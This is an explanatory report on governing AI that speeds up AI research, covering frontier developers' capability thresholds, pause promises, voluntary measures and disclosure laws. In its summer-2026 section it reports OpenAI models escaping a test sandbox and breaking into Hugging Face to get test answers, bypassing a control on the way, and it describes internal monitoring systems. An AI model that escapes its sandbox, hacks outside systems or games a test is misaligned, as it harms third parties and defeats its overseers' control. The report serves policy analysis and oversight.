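# Governing AI that speeds up AI research: disclosure, staged deployment and speed limits among competing developers

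## How AI speeds up AI research, and why no developer slows down alone

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) now use their existing models to help build the next ones. A model writes code for training its successor, runs experiments, makes practice tasks and grades the answers. The successor then does more of the same work. This cycle is the improvement loop. AI research acceleration is how much faster AI capabilities advance because AI does part of the research. The loop runs mainly inside the frontier developers, the few companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. They include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta.

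In 1964, long before AI was used in AI research, the computer scientist I. J. Good predicted that the first machine smarter than people would set off an "intelligence explosion". *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop where company researchers, officials and academics discussed how close that prospect was. Participants saw two dangers in AI rapidly speeding up its own development. People would understand less of the research as AI did more of it, and they would have less time to notice and respond to a dangerous new ability.

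Proposals to control how AI speeds up AI research rely on institutions that oversee developers, rules that make developers use new models in stages, and disclosure of what models do inside the company. All of these proposals must account for competition, because a developer that slows down alone expects to fall behind.

### Where the loop closes

A frontier model goes through five stages. In pretraining, a neural network learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text and other data. This takes a great deal of compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI models. In post-training, the developer turns this predictor into a useful assistant, largely by setting it tasks and rewarding successful attempts. A growing part of recent progress comes from post-training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary of an international scientific assessment. The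 developer then tests the model for dangerous abilities and unwanted behaviour. In the next stage, internal deployment, the company's own staff use the model. Finally, the company may release it to the public.

During internal deployment, a finished or nearly finished model starts contributing to the earlier stages of the next one. An employee of a frontier developer told Toner and colleagues that he had used in-house AI tools to make about a thousand simulated environments for training future models, far more than he could have built himself. Developers also use models to filter training data and grade answers on a massive scale, work that once needed human judgement. OpenAI has disclosed that its research team used its coding model, Codex, to monitor and debug the training run for Codex releases. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno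 and colleagues, 2026) cites this disclosure as typical of what companies already reveal.

Developers use new models to speed up their own research before the public has access to them. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company polled its research staff in March 2026 on how much more they produced with a model named Mythos Preview. Anthropic did not officially announce the model until April 7, and even then declined to release it generally.

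A rule that applies only from release therefore reaches a model after it has already worked on its successor. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, describe internal deployment as "upstream" of public release and trace the regulatory gap to product law, where duties begin when goods enter the market. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill from September 2025, would let regulators enforce its rules only after a company released a system externally. California's and New York's 2025 laws do cover internal use, but both leave key terms such as "extensively" undefined. Models used internally are also often less restrained. Staff may work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and may let them do things no customer's chatbot can, such as launch training runs.

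### Assistance and full recursive self-improvement

So far, AI has assisted human researchers. In full recursive self-improvement, each AI would do essentially all the work of building its successor. Anthropic said in June 2026 that it had not reached that point and that reaching it was not inevitable.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) sorts 1,250 recent papers by who checks the improvements. The range runs from systems where a person reviews every change to systems that generate, check and apply their own changes without review. Nearly all the papers fall in between, with changes checked automatically, for example by a test suite, and people auditing the results. The survey covers only published work, though, and the most advanced practice is inside companies that publish selectively.

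Anthropic's evidence is more specific about what people still do. Its models have become very good at reaching goals that people set. In one recurring test, a model must speed up the code that trains a small AI system. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. These multiples depend heavily on how slow the starting code is, so they do not translate into faster training of real models. In another project, AI agents worked on the open safety problem of whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the floor and the ceiling of performance. The agents closed 97%, using 800 cumulative hours and roughly $18,000 of compute. People still chose the problem and wrote the scoring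 rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

Research judgement is harder to test. Anthropic took 129 moments when its researchers had gone off course, showed models only the work up to that point, and asked for a next step. A separate Claude model judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the human's in 64% of cases. But in 127 other cases, where the researcher's next step had been strong, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time, so good researchers probably still had better judgement in the spring of 2026.

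The loop can matter a great deal even without full automation. If people choose the research directions and AI does the rest, each researcher guides far more work than before. These gains may compound, but experts disagree about whether they will. Among workshop participants with strong views, some expected rapid progress to a high degree of automation and others expected an early plateau. Toner and colleagues doubt that new data would resolve the disagreement, because the two camps start from different assumptions about how AI research works.

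### What Anthropic's figures measure

Three figures from the report Anthropic published on June 4, 2026 have dominated discussion since. As of May, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In the March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would without any AI model.

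The company calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity. It also expects that the true gain in March was somewhat below fourfold, citing research by the evaluation organisation METR that found developers overestimate how much AI helps them. Some of the extra code is work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, for example, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for one class of error, a clean-up that the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years. The clean-up was useful, but it was not equivalent to four years of research.

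Even a true eightfold gain in coding speed would make research much less than eight times faster. Suppose coding takes up half of a project's time. Speeding it up eightfold shrinks that half to a sixteenth, so the project takes nine sixteenths of its former time and runs about 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double the project's speed. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, and Anthropic reports running into it when Claude was producing so much code that human review became the bottleneck.

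Faster research does not necessarily mean faster growth in capabilities, which also depends on compute and on whether good ideas are left to find. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, reviewed the evidence in August 2026 and found it limited. Anthropic's own benchmarking put its Mythos models on a steeper trend than before, but independent benchmarking by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up.

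Outside critics such as the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa went further. He told Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* that more AI-written code shows a helpful technology rather than "a great leap", and he doubted that the company's call for a brake was genuine. Anthropic had confidentially filed for a stock market listing only days earlier. That timing is a reason to want outside measurements, but it does not make the company's figures false. The figures are decent evidence that AI has changed how Anthropic's staff work, but weak evidence of how fast frontier AI is advancing.

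### The competitive problem

If a developer stops using its best model for research because of the danger, it falls behind rivals that carry on in the capability that helps build the next model. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* uses game theory to explain that everyone may be safer if all slow down together, but whoever slows down alone risks defeat. Countries face the same problem. American developers and officials fear that slowing down would hand the lead to China, whose open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are closing the gap.

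Anthropic argued in June that a pause by one company would change who is in the lead and accomplish much less than a joint pause. It said it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. That promise requires little of the company until someone can verify whether the others have slowed down.

### The summer of 2026

The US government was already looking for a federal approach when Anthropic's report appeared. The White House had issued an executive order on advanced AI on June 1, and OpenAI had published a blueprint for federal law the next day, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The week after Anthropic's report, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for an international organisation that could slow frontier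 development when needed, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*.

On July 21 OpenAI revealed that two AI models had escaped an isolated environment during a cybersecurity test and reached the open internet. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company had just released, and the other was a stronger research model. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get the answers to the test. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected it to the test. Altman said that the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training.

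The incident is relevant to when rules should start to apply. OpenAI described the stronger model as an internal-only prototype that it had never intended to release and had since deactivated. A law that applied only from public release would never have covered that model. Because the incident arose in a test of hacking skill, it is not evidence about the speed of the improvement loop.

A week later, on July 28, employees of the frontier developers published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automated research could push capabilities beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and that competition keeps each company and country from slowing down alone. They asked only that the US government support international work on the technical and political methods needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. Pacing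 means limiting how fast capabilities advance without halting development. The signatories did not ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken with many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" but do want the option of one.

The top signatories were Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. A copy of the list that akrolsmir saved on launch day (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026) has 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. Of the total, 533 came from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The total passed 1,300 in the following weeks. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter as companies, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its wording. Still, the signatories were a minority of the workforce. *Frontier Lab Employee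 Open Letter* (Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi) reproduces a rough count, based on LinkedIn figures, of just under 10% of Anthropic's staff, about 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's.

The letter's breadth comes partly from its vagueness. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks AI could well destroy civilisation, accused it of understatement. IFP objected that "pacing" could cover almost any policy and proposed a narrower version. This would define in advance which kinds of automated research are too dangerous, and steer the compute and talent of any developer that crossed the line towards safety work or spreading existing AI. Capabilities might still advance much faster under this scheme than they did in 2026.

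### The instruments

The proposed institutions range from a stronger Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, to the international organisation that OpenAI wants. Some proposals would give outside assessors, called embedded evaluators, continuing, employee-like access to developers' staff, systems and records.

Staged deployment rules act directly on the loop in which AI models help build more capable ones. A capability threshold is a level of ability or acceleration, set in advance, that triggers stricter safeguards or a stop. A waiting period is a fixed time after training during which a developer may not use a new model to make future models more capable, though the developer could still test it.

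Disclosure can be public or confidential. Its main form is the risk report, in which a developer argues in writing, with evidence, how dangerous its models are. If an outside assessor also publishes findings, the developer may have a redaction right, which lets it remove confidential information first. Charnock and colleagues want developers to disclose, among other things, how long their internal models run without human steering and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. They also warn that if a company announced it was moving much of its compute to internal research, its competitors might feel compelled to do the same. They therefore propose that developers send such figures to regulators or to outside parties bound by confidentiality agreements.

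## The view that developers should set their own limits

A frontier developer could adopt most of these instruments now, without a law or a treaty. When the leaders of six AI companies came to the White House in September 2026, President Trump told reporters that AI firms should police themselves, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The companies are less sure. Even Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, recommends that third parties judge developers' safety arguments. The industry argues that self-imposed limits can start at once and give lawmakers a working model to copy.

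### Knowledge and speed

Developers' staff know how long each model took to build, which experiments AI ran and where human review delayed the work. Outsiders mostly have to depend on what developers tell them. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) relies partly on this inside knowledge. When the company tests whether a model could help someone build a weapon, it has to allow for attackers who try harder than its own testers. But it does not expect anyone to try much harder than Google to speed up AI research, so it can treat its own rate of progress as evidence of how much a model speeds up that research.

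Companies can also act within days. After its models broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI immediately stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research clusters. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published four weeks after disclosing the breach, reports that the company then paused reinforcement learning, the reward-based part of training, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI also put its largest planned training run on hold and built a monitoring system. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything worrying to automated investigators. If staff cannot rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes, they should pause the activity. The monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much compute as the work it covers.

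No legislature could have written such rules in four weeks, and few would have known to ask for them. Amodei, who wants legislation, wrote in June 2026 that a "slow and rickety policy apparatus" was facing risks that compound quickly.

A company can also correct its own mistakes. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, required stricter safeguards for a model that could copy itself and keep itself running without human help. A year later, the company decided that this ability, at the level it had first considered, did not call for stricter safeguards, and made it a checkpoint for further testing instead. A statute might have kept the wrong threshold in force for years. But a company can also drop a threshold that was right, and in both cases it judges for itself. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026.

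### The race to the top

A company's knowledge and speed are of little use if it has no motive to restrain itself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) sees that motive in a "Race to the Top", in which companies compete on safety as they do on price or quality. He explains it mainly through hiring. He writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks each of them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes apply similar pressure.

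When a developer publishes a safety technique, its competitors can use it to make their own models safer without repeating the research. Published risk analyses also help the public and governments oversee the industry.

Amodei gives no figures for the hiring effect and does not name a practice that spread this way. The evidence is better for the spread of published methods. Anthropic released its first policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks over the following months. In notes to its current framework, OpenAI acknowledges that two of its internal reports parallel Anthropic's and credits Meta's framework for help with its own criteria. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have published such a policy.

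But governments were also pushing companies to publish policies. Sixteen companies promised to do so at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and four more joined later, so competition on safety does not fully explain these policies.

The race to the top should also work less well for pacing than for most safety practices. A company loses little by copying a rival's filter against bioweapons questions, but copying a six-week delay sets it back six weeks. Amodei admits that the race to the top works best when the safest company is also in the lead, but that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. He also accepts that commercial competition drives a "very real" race to the bottom.

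### What the thresholds require

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each set capability thresholds for AI research. Anthropic's current version took effect on July 8, 2026, and Google DeepMind's dates from April. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is older, but OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that the framework is still the foundation of its approach.

| Threshold | Trigger | What the company must then do |
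|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: automated research | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or AI has plausibly doubled the pace of progress | Log and analyse all critical development work, test model behaviour systematically, pursue ambitious security research, and publish risk reports with outside review |
| OpenAI: High | A model helps as much as a strong mid-career engineer assisting every researcher would have in 2024 | Meet a higher security standard |
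| OpenAI: Critical | A superhuman AI research scientist exists, or a generation of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Halt further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind: acceleration | Use of AI has made progress substantially faster than historical rates | Strengthen security, and approve a safety case before release or high-risk internal use |
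| Google DeepMind: automation | AI can do all the work of any Google team improving AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost | Strengthen security further, and approve the same kind of safety case |

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable.

Anthropic's doubling refers to progress in AI capabilities, not to how much researchers produce. If developers train with three times as much compute in a normal year and their algorithms become three times as efficient, effective scale grows ninefold. Doubling the pace would fit two such years into one, so effective scale would grow about 81-fold. To count as a doubling, the new pace must be twice what Anthropic would otherwise expect and twice the fastest it has seen over at least three model generations without much help from AI. Automation must also plausibly account for much of the change.

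In July Anthropic clarified that AI could be responsible for most research progress without meeting the doubling test. This could happen if human researchers ran out of ideas just as AI began to contribute more, so that overall progress stayed level. Anthropic reasoned that a level trend may well stay level, and that the threshold exists to catch the start of runaway acceleration. A company could therefore depend heavily on AI for its research without meeting the acceleration test, although replacing its researchers entirely would still count. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", and said in autumn 2026 that it had met the threshold.

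OpenAI's Critical threshold nominally has the toughest consequence, because it is the only one that requires the company to halt. But it takes effect late. At five times the 2024 pace, seven months would bring almost three years of progress. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* makes this objection and adds that OpenAI assesses itself. In the safety document for its GPT-5.5 model, self-improvement was the only tracked risk that no outside evaluator had assessed.

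The halt lasts only until OpenAI has specified the safeguards it considers adequate. OpenAI has not announced that any model has reached Critical for self-improvement, but the same instruction applies at its Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and on August 7, 2026, it concluded that a model called Astra might have reached that threshold. Some training and evaluation continued in research environments that met new security rules, while many other workloads stayed paused until staff could move them. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating and described stronger safeguards for release. In practice, the "halt" was a partial pause of a few weeks, during which OpenAI wrote and applied its own standard. In the 2025 framework, OpenAI also said it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but on August 18 it still described that update as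 future work.

OpenAI is also trying to build something very close to what its self-improvement threshold describes. *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, from September 2026, lists an automated AI researcher among the company's main goals, along with finding ways to keep people in the loop. OpenAI may still be sincere about the threshold, but it would have to halt just as it reached one of those goals.

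Google DeepMind's rules leave more room to continue developing a model. The company needs a safety case to release a model that has passed either research threshold, or to use it internally in high-risk ways, but not for "further development". It could therefore keep training a model that it had judged too dangerous to release.

### Who decides

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member in charge of the policy, make the final decision. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of the directors. Anthropic needs explicit approval from both bodies only when its case for going ahead rests largely on the argument that rivals' models already pose similar risks. The trust can also demand an outside review of a risk report. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, leadership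 accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the process. Google DeepMind refers only to "the appropriate governance function". A review of the April update, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls its governance section thin.

No one outside the three companies can overrule their decisions. That matters because companies do not always heed internal warnings. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a New York Times investigation which found that OpenAI executives had brushed aside safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

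All three frameworks also let developers relax their limits when competitors are less careful. Anthropic may justify going ahead by pointing to the risk other developers already create. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if it confirms that a rival has released a comparably dangerous system without similar protection. It must announce the change, stay more protective than the rival and judge that the change adds no meaningful risk overall. Google DeepMind may accept weaker security than it recommends if that security is at least as strong as what others apply to similar models. These clauses make sense for each company, since its own caution achieves less when rivals aren't cautious, but together they let the least careful developer influence everyone else's standards.

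### The promise to pause

Anthropic used to promise more than it does now. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the original policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability. Later versions kept a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, but Anthropic replaced that commitment on February 24, 2026.

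The policy now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of other developers from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic commits to delaying models that cross its automated research threshold in two situations. If it is clearly ahead and no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If every competitor at that level has strong safety measures, Anthropic will match them, and delay until it can. Neither commitment applies when a careless rival is close behind, which is when competitive pressure is greatest. In that case, Anthropic promises only to "strongly consider" pausing. An April revision made explicit that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it sees fit.

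The company's main reason is that if it paused alone, the least careful companies would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. Announcing the new version, Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons: its thresholds had turned out to be so ambiguous that it often could not tell whether a model had crossed one, the political climate had turned against regulation, and some of the strongest safeguards might be impossible for one company alone. The think tank RAND, for example, had described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher safeguards so loosely that it was sure to comply, but it thought that would go against the purpose of the policy.

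Critics saw Anthropic's revision of its policy as a broken promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi wrote that the company had abandoned many commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous, and treated the change as a question of trust. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the revision, replied that specific commitments had been a mistake from the start and that public goals work better. He was not at Anthropic when it made the original commitments.

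The timing of the revision gives the critics some support. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic (2026) reported that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had crossed an earlier AI research threshold. That threshold called for a written case about the risk of models pursuing goals of their own, and the company published a report on that risk. It was therefore not avoiding an immediate duty to pause, but it did drop the stronger promise as its models approached the higher thresholds.

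Anthropic is probably right that a lone pause achieves less than a joint one. But a promise made in advance gives rivals and governments something to rely on. A company that withdraws a promise because keeping it might become expensive makes its later promises less believable, including the promise to slow down if others do.

### Slowing down anyway

Nine months later Anthropic slowed down without any rule requiring it to. The measures that Amodei announced on November 30, as described by Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, affect several stages of a model's life:

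- Anthropic will keep each new frontier-advancing model out of research on its successors for the first 14 days after training. Amodei describes this waiting period as an experiment and may lengthen it.
- Pretraining of the next generation moves from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Anthropic will use the time to protect the new model's trained parameters from theft and to work on its behaviour, and it will extend the delay if progress disappoints.
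- General release of new frontier models waits until the company's misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests, have improved. Some launches have already slipped.
- More than 100 technical staff are moving to safety and security work, including several of the most senior people in capabilities research. Dozens had moved in the preceding months.

Anthropic said that no safety or security incident had caused the delay to pretraining. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are "rarely more than a few months apart". If that is right, Anthropic gave up a sizeable part of any lead it had, a day after Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap by its Gemini model. OpenAI also lost research time when it paused in August, although that pause followed a breach. Both cases suggest that a developer can slow down alone despite competition.

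Anthropic's voluntary steps are weaker evidence that such limits will last. The fourteen-day wait is much shorter than the one Amodei wants the law to impose, and Anthropic decides which models count as advancing the frontier. Amodei describes the steps as voluntary and unilateral and hopes to "formalize" them over time. Until then, the company can freely shorten or drop them. Amodei, who came up with the idea of a race to the top, no longer relies on it alone and asks for legislation in the same essay.

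### The White House Accord and federal testing

The closest thing to a shared standard is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six company leaders signed on September 29, 2026. The six were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. Trump now prefers the term "super intelligence" for AI of any kind.

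Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control. First, the developer monitors its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment, looks for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and keeps models from breaking into systems. An internal team then checks that these controls work and that staff fix the problems they find. Next, an independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls. Finally, an independent board committee receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure the company acts on them.

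This is a sensible structure, and the board committee would let safety staff bypass an unwilling chief executive. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. But the accord creates no new legal requirements. It has no deadlines, capability thresholds or penalties, and it gives nobody outside a company the power to stop a release or a training run. The auditor checks whether a company's controls work as intended, so a company with modest controls could pass. The dangers that the accord names do not include AI research acceleration.

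The companies also gave up little by signing. Deutscher (2026) points out in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that they already followed several of the practices, and that one of OpenAI's models had bypassed such a control on its way to Hugging Face. Trump called the accord "morally binding". His adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility, while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", as Basu reports. The accord's text leaves open the possibility of turning the measures into law later.

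Federal testing has also relied on developers' consent. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, access to major new models before and after public release. Government testers can bring expertise that a company lacks, especially on weapons, and they have no stake in when a model launches. But the agreements gave them no power to block a release. Because access was tied to release, the testers could also miss models that a developer used only internally.

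## The view that the law should require disclosure

Voluntary agreements let each developer decide which models outsiders see and what outsiders learn about them. A disclosure law would take that decision away from developers but leave them most others, including what to train and how fast. They would have to report what their models can do, what they use them for and what goes wrong.

Supporters argue that governments cannot write good limits on AI's part in AI research without seeing how it is used there. A legislature that tried to set a limit now would be guessing at both what to measure and what number to choose. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026), METR's president called it critical that policymakers have reliable facts about how AI systems have behaved.

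Ajeya Cotra works on METR's risk investigations but wrote *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) in a personal capacity. Cotra argues that nobody can yet write proper standards against loss of control, meaning AI systems that people can no longer direct or stop. Companies, scientists and officials have no shared understanding of how large the risk is, what each company does about it or whether those measures work. Companies' public claims are mostly too imprecise to prove or disprove, so an auditor would currently have little to check.

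Publicity may also change how developers behave. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) suggests that a duty to report safety test results could deter companies from sacrificing safety for speed and bring AI's reporting habits closer to aviation's. There is little direct evidence of this from AI companies, but outside scrutiny has found problems. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

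Publishing a claim also lets critics dispute it. Anthropic published a risk report in August 2026. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### What the laws require

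California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act all impose disclosure duties. The two state laws deal specifically with frontier developers. The AI Act covers AI in general, and a voluntary code of practice sets out how providers of the most capable models can comply with it.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | August 2025 for general-purpose models; fines from August 2026 |
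| Developers covered | Those training models with more than 10^26 operations; main duties only above $500 million in annual revenue | Those above the same two thresholds | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market; strictest duties presumed above 10^25 operations |
| Published | Safety framework; a report with each new model | Much the same | Summary of training data; under the code, summaries of safety documents where necessary |
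| Filed privately | Summaries of risk from internal use, normally every three months | Similar periodic summaries | Safety framework and a report on each model |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
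| Whistleblowers | Protects staff who handle the gravest risks; large developers need an anonymous channel | No provision of its own | The EU's general whistleblower directive applies |
| Internal deployment | Covered | Covered | Disputed |

SB 53 gives some legal force to the limits companies set for themselves. A large developer must follow the safety framework it publishes, and must publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. Anthropic can still revise its policy as often as it likes, but it would break the law if it ignored the version in force. The penalty is light, since $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold, and the companies at the frontier earn far more.

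SB 53 covers internal deployment in two ways. A company must explain in its framework how it manages catastrophic risk from using its own models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of that risk. But Charnock and colleagues point out that the law does not specify what information about internal deployments those summaries should contain.

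The definition of catastrophic risk leaves a larger gap because it omits the acceleration of AI research. It requires a foreseeable danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident in which a model helps make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. A company whose models doubled the pace of its research would not have to report the doubling unless it also concluded that one of the listed dangers had grown.

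The duty to report incidents is also narrow. Under California's SB 53, developers must report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. They must also report a model that deceives them to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The July break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so SB 53 would have required a report only if the models had deceived OpenAI in a way that met those conditions.

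California's whistleblower protection applies to employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. That excludes most of the researchers who run the improvement loop, though California's general labour law still protects anyone who reports a violation. METR's January 2025 post *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* had called for much stronger whistleblower protection, so that the public could trust companies to follow their own policies on models they never release.

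New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to follow California's law closely. It adds a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, higher penalties for repeat violations and a dedicated office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Neither state lets officials test a model and block it.

### Does the AI Act reach internal deployment?

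The AI Act applies when a provider places a system or model on the EU market or puts a system into service. It is unclear whether a company does either by using a model only in-house. Pistillo's legal commentary *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (2026) treats the question as open and sets out the readings on each side.

The best textual argument that the Act covers internal use is that its definition of "putting into service" includes supplying a system for the provider's own use in the Union. A company that gives its Dublin staff a new research agent arguably does this. The Act also covers organisations located in the Union that use AI systems, and companies elsewhere if people use a system's output in the Union. On a broad reading, that last rule could cover a model that runs only in California if people use its output in Europe.

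But the duties that matter most for frontier AI apply to general-purpose models, not to the systems built from them, and for models the Act refers only to placing on the market. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs that guide the Act's interpretation, exempts a company's own model when the company uses it for purely internal processes, unless those processes are essential to providing a product to others. Building the next commercial model looks fairly essential to a company that sells models, so a frontier developer might not be able to rely on this exemption.

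Companies could also invoke two exceptions for research. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models developed and put into service only for scientific research and development. An in-house research model might qualify, but one that staff also use for other work, or that the company later sells, would be hard to describe as built only for research. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market or a system enters service. If in-house use already counts as putting a system into service, that exception ends when internal deployment begins. Pistillo concludes that a careful reading can reconcile the provisions, but the question remains unsettled.

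The code of practice partly addresses the problem. It lists the ability to automate AI research among the sources of systemic risk, and it requires a company's report on a model to describe how the company has used the model, including to develop other models. But the report is due only by the time the model goes on the market, so the code leaves the same gap as other rules that start at release.

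### Federal attempts to override the states

Congress could replace the state laws with a single federal one, and the White House wants it to. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states with the loss of federal broadband money. The order also directed officials to draft a federal law that would override state rules.

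An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so SB 53 stands unless Congress or a court removes it. Companies were still preparing for state rules in autumn 2026. That October, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) listed measures from New York and Illinois among those pushing developers to adopt more formal procedures.

Developers have a fair complaint about having to satisfy fifty legislatures, and a federal law with equal or stronger duties would answer it. If a federal law only overrode the state rules, developers would no longer have to tell California about risks from internal use, and the American government would depend on them to volunteer that information.

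### What reports on the improvement loop would contain

The current laws focus on danger. To follow the improvement loop, officials would also need to know how much of the research AI does and whether people can keep up with it. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose fourteen metrics for this. Several track the "oversight gap", which is how much human understanding and control the research needs minus how much it gets. AI can widen the gap by producing more work than people can check, or narrow it by giving people better tools and more time to check.

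The simplest thing to disclose is the share of research that AI does. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) proposes standard indicators, such as the share of code changes or experiments that AI agents complete, so that officials could compare companies. According to Bodkin and colleagues, Anthropic has already reported that Claude "led" 26% of its research and development work in August 2026, meaning that Claude completed most of a task from a broad request while a person supervised, corrected and approved. OpenAI has published figures on how fast its researchers run experiments and how often they have to step in. Neither company has said what level of any of these figures would lead it to slow down.

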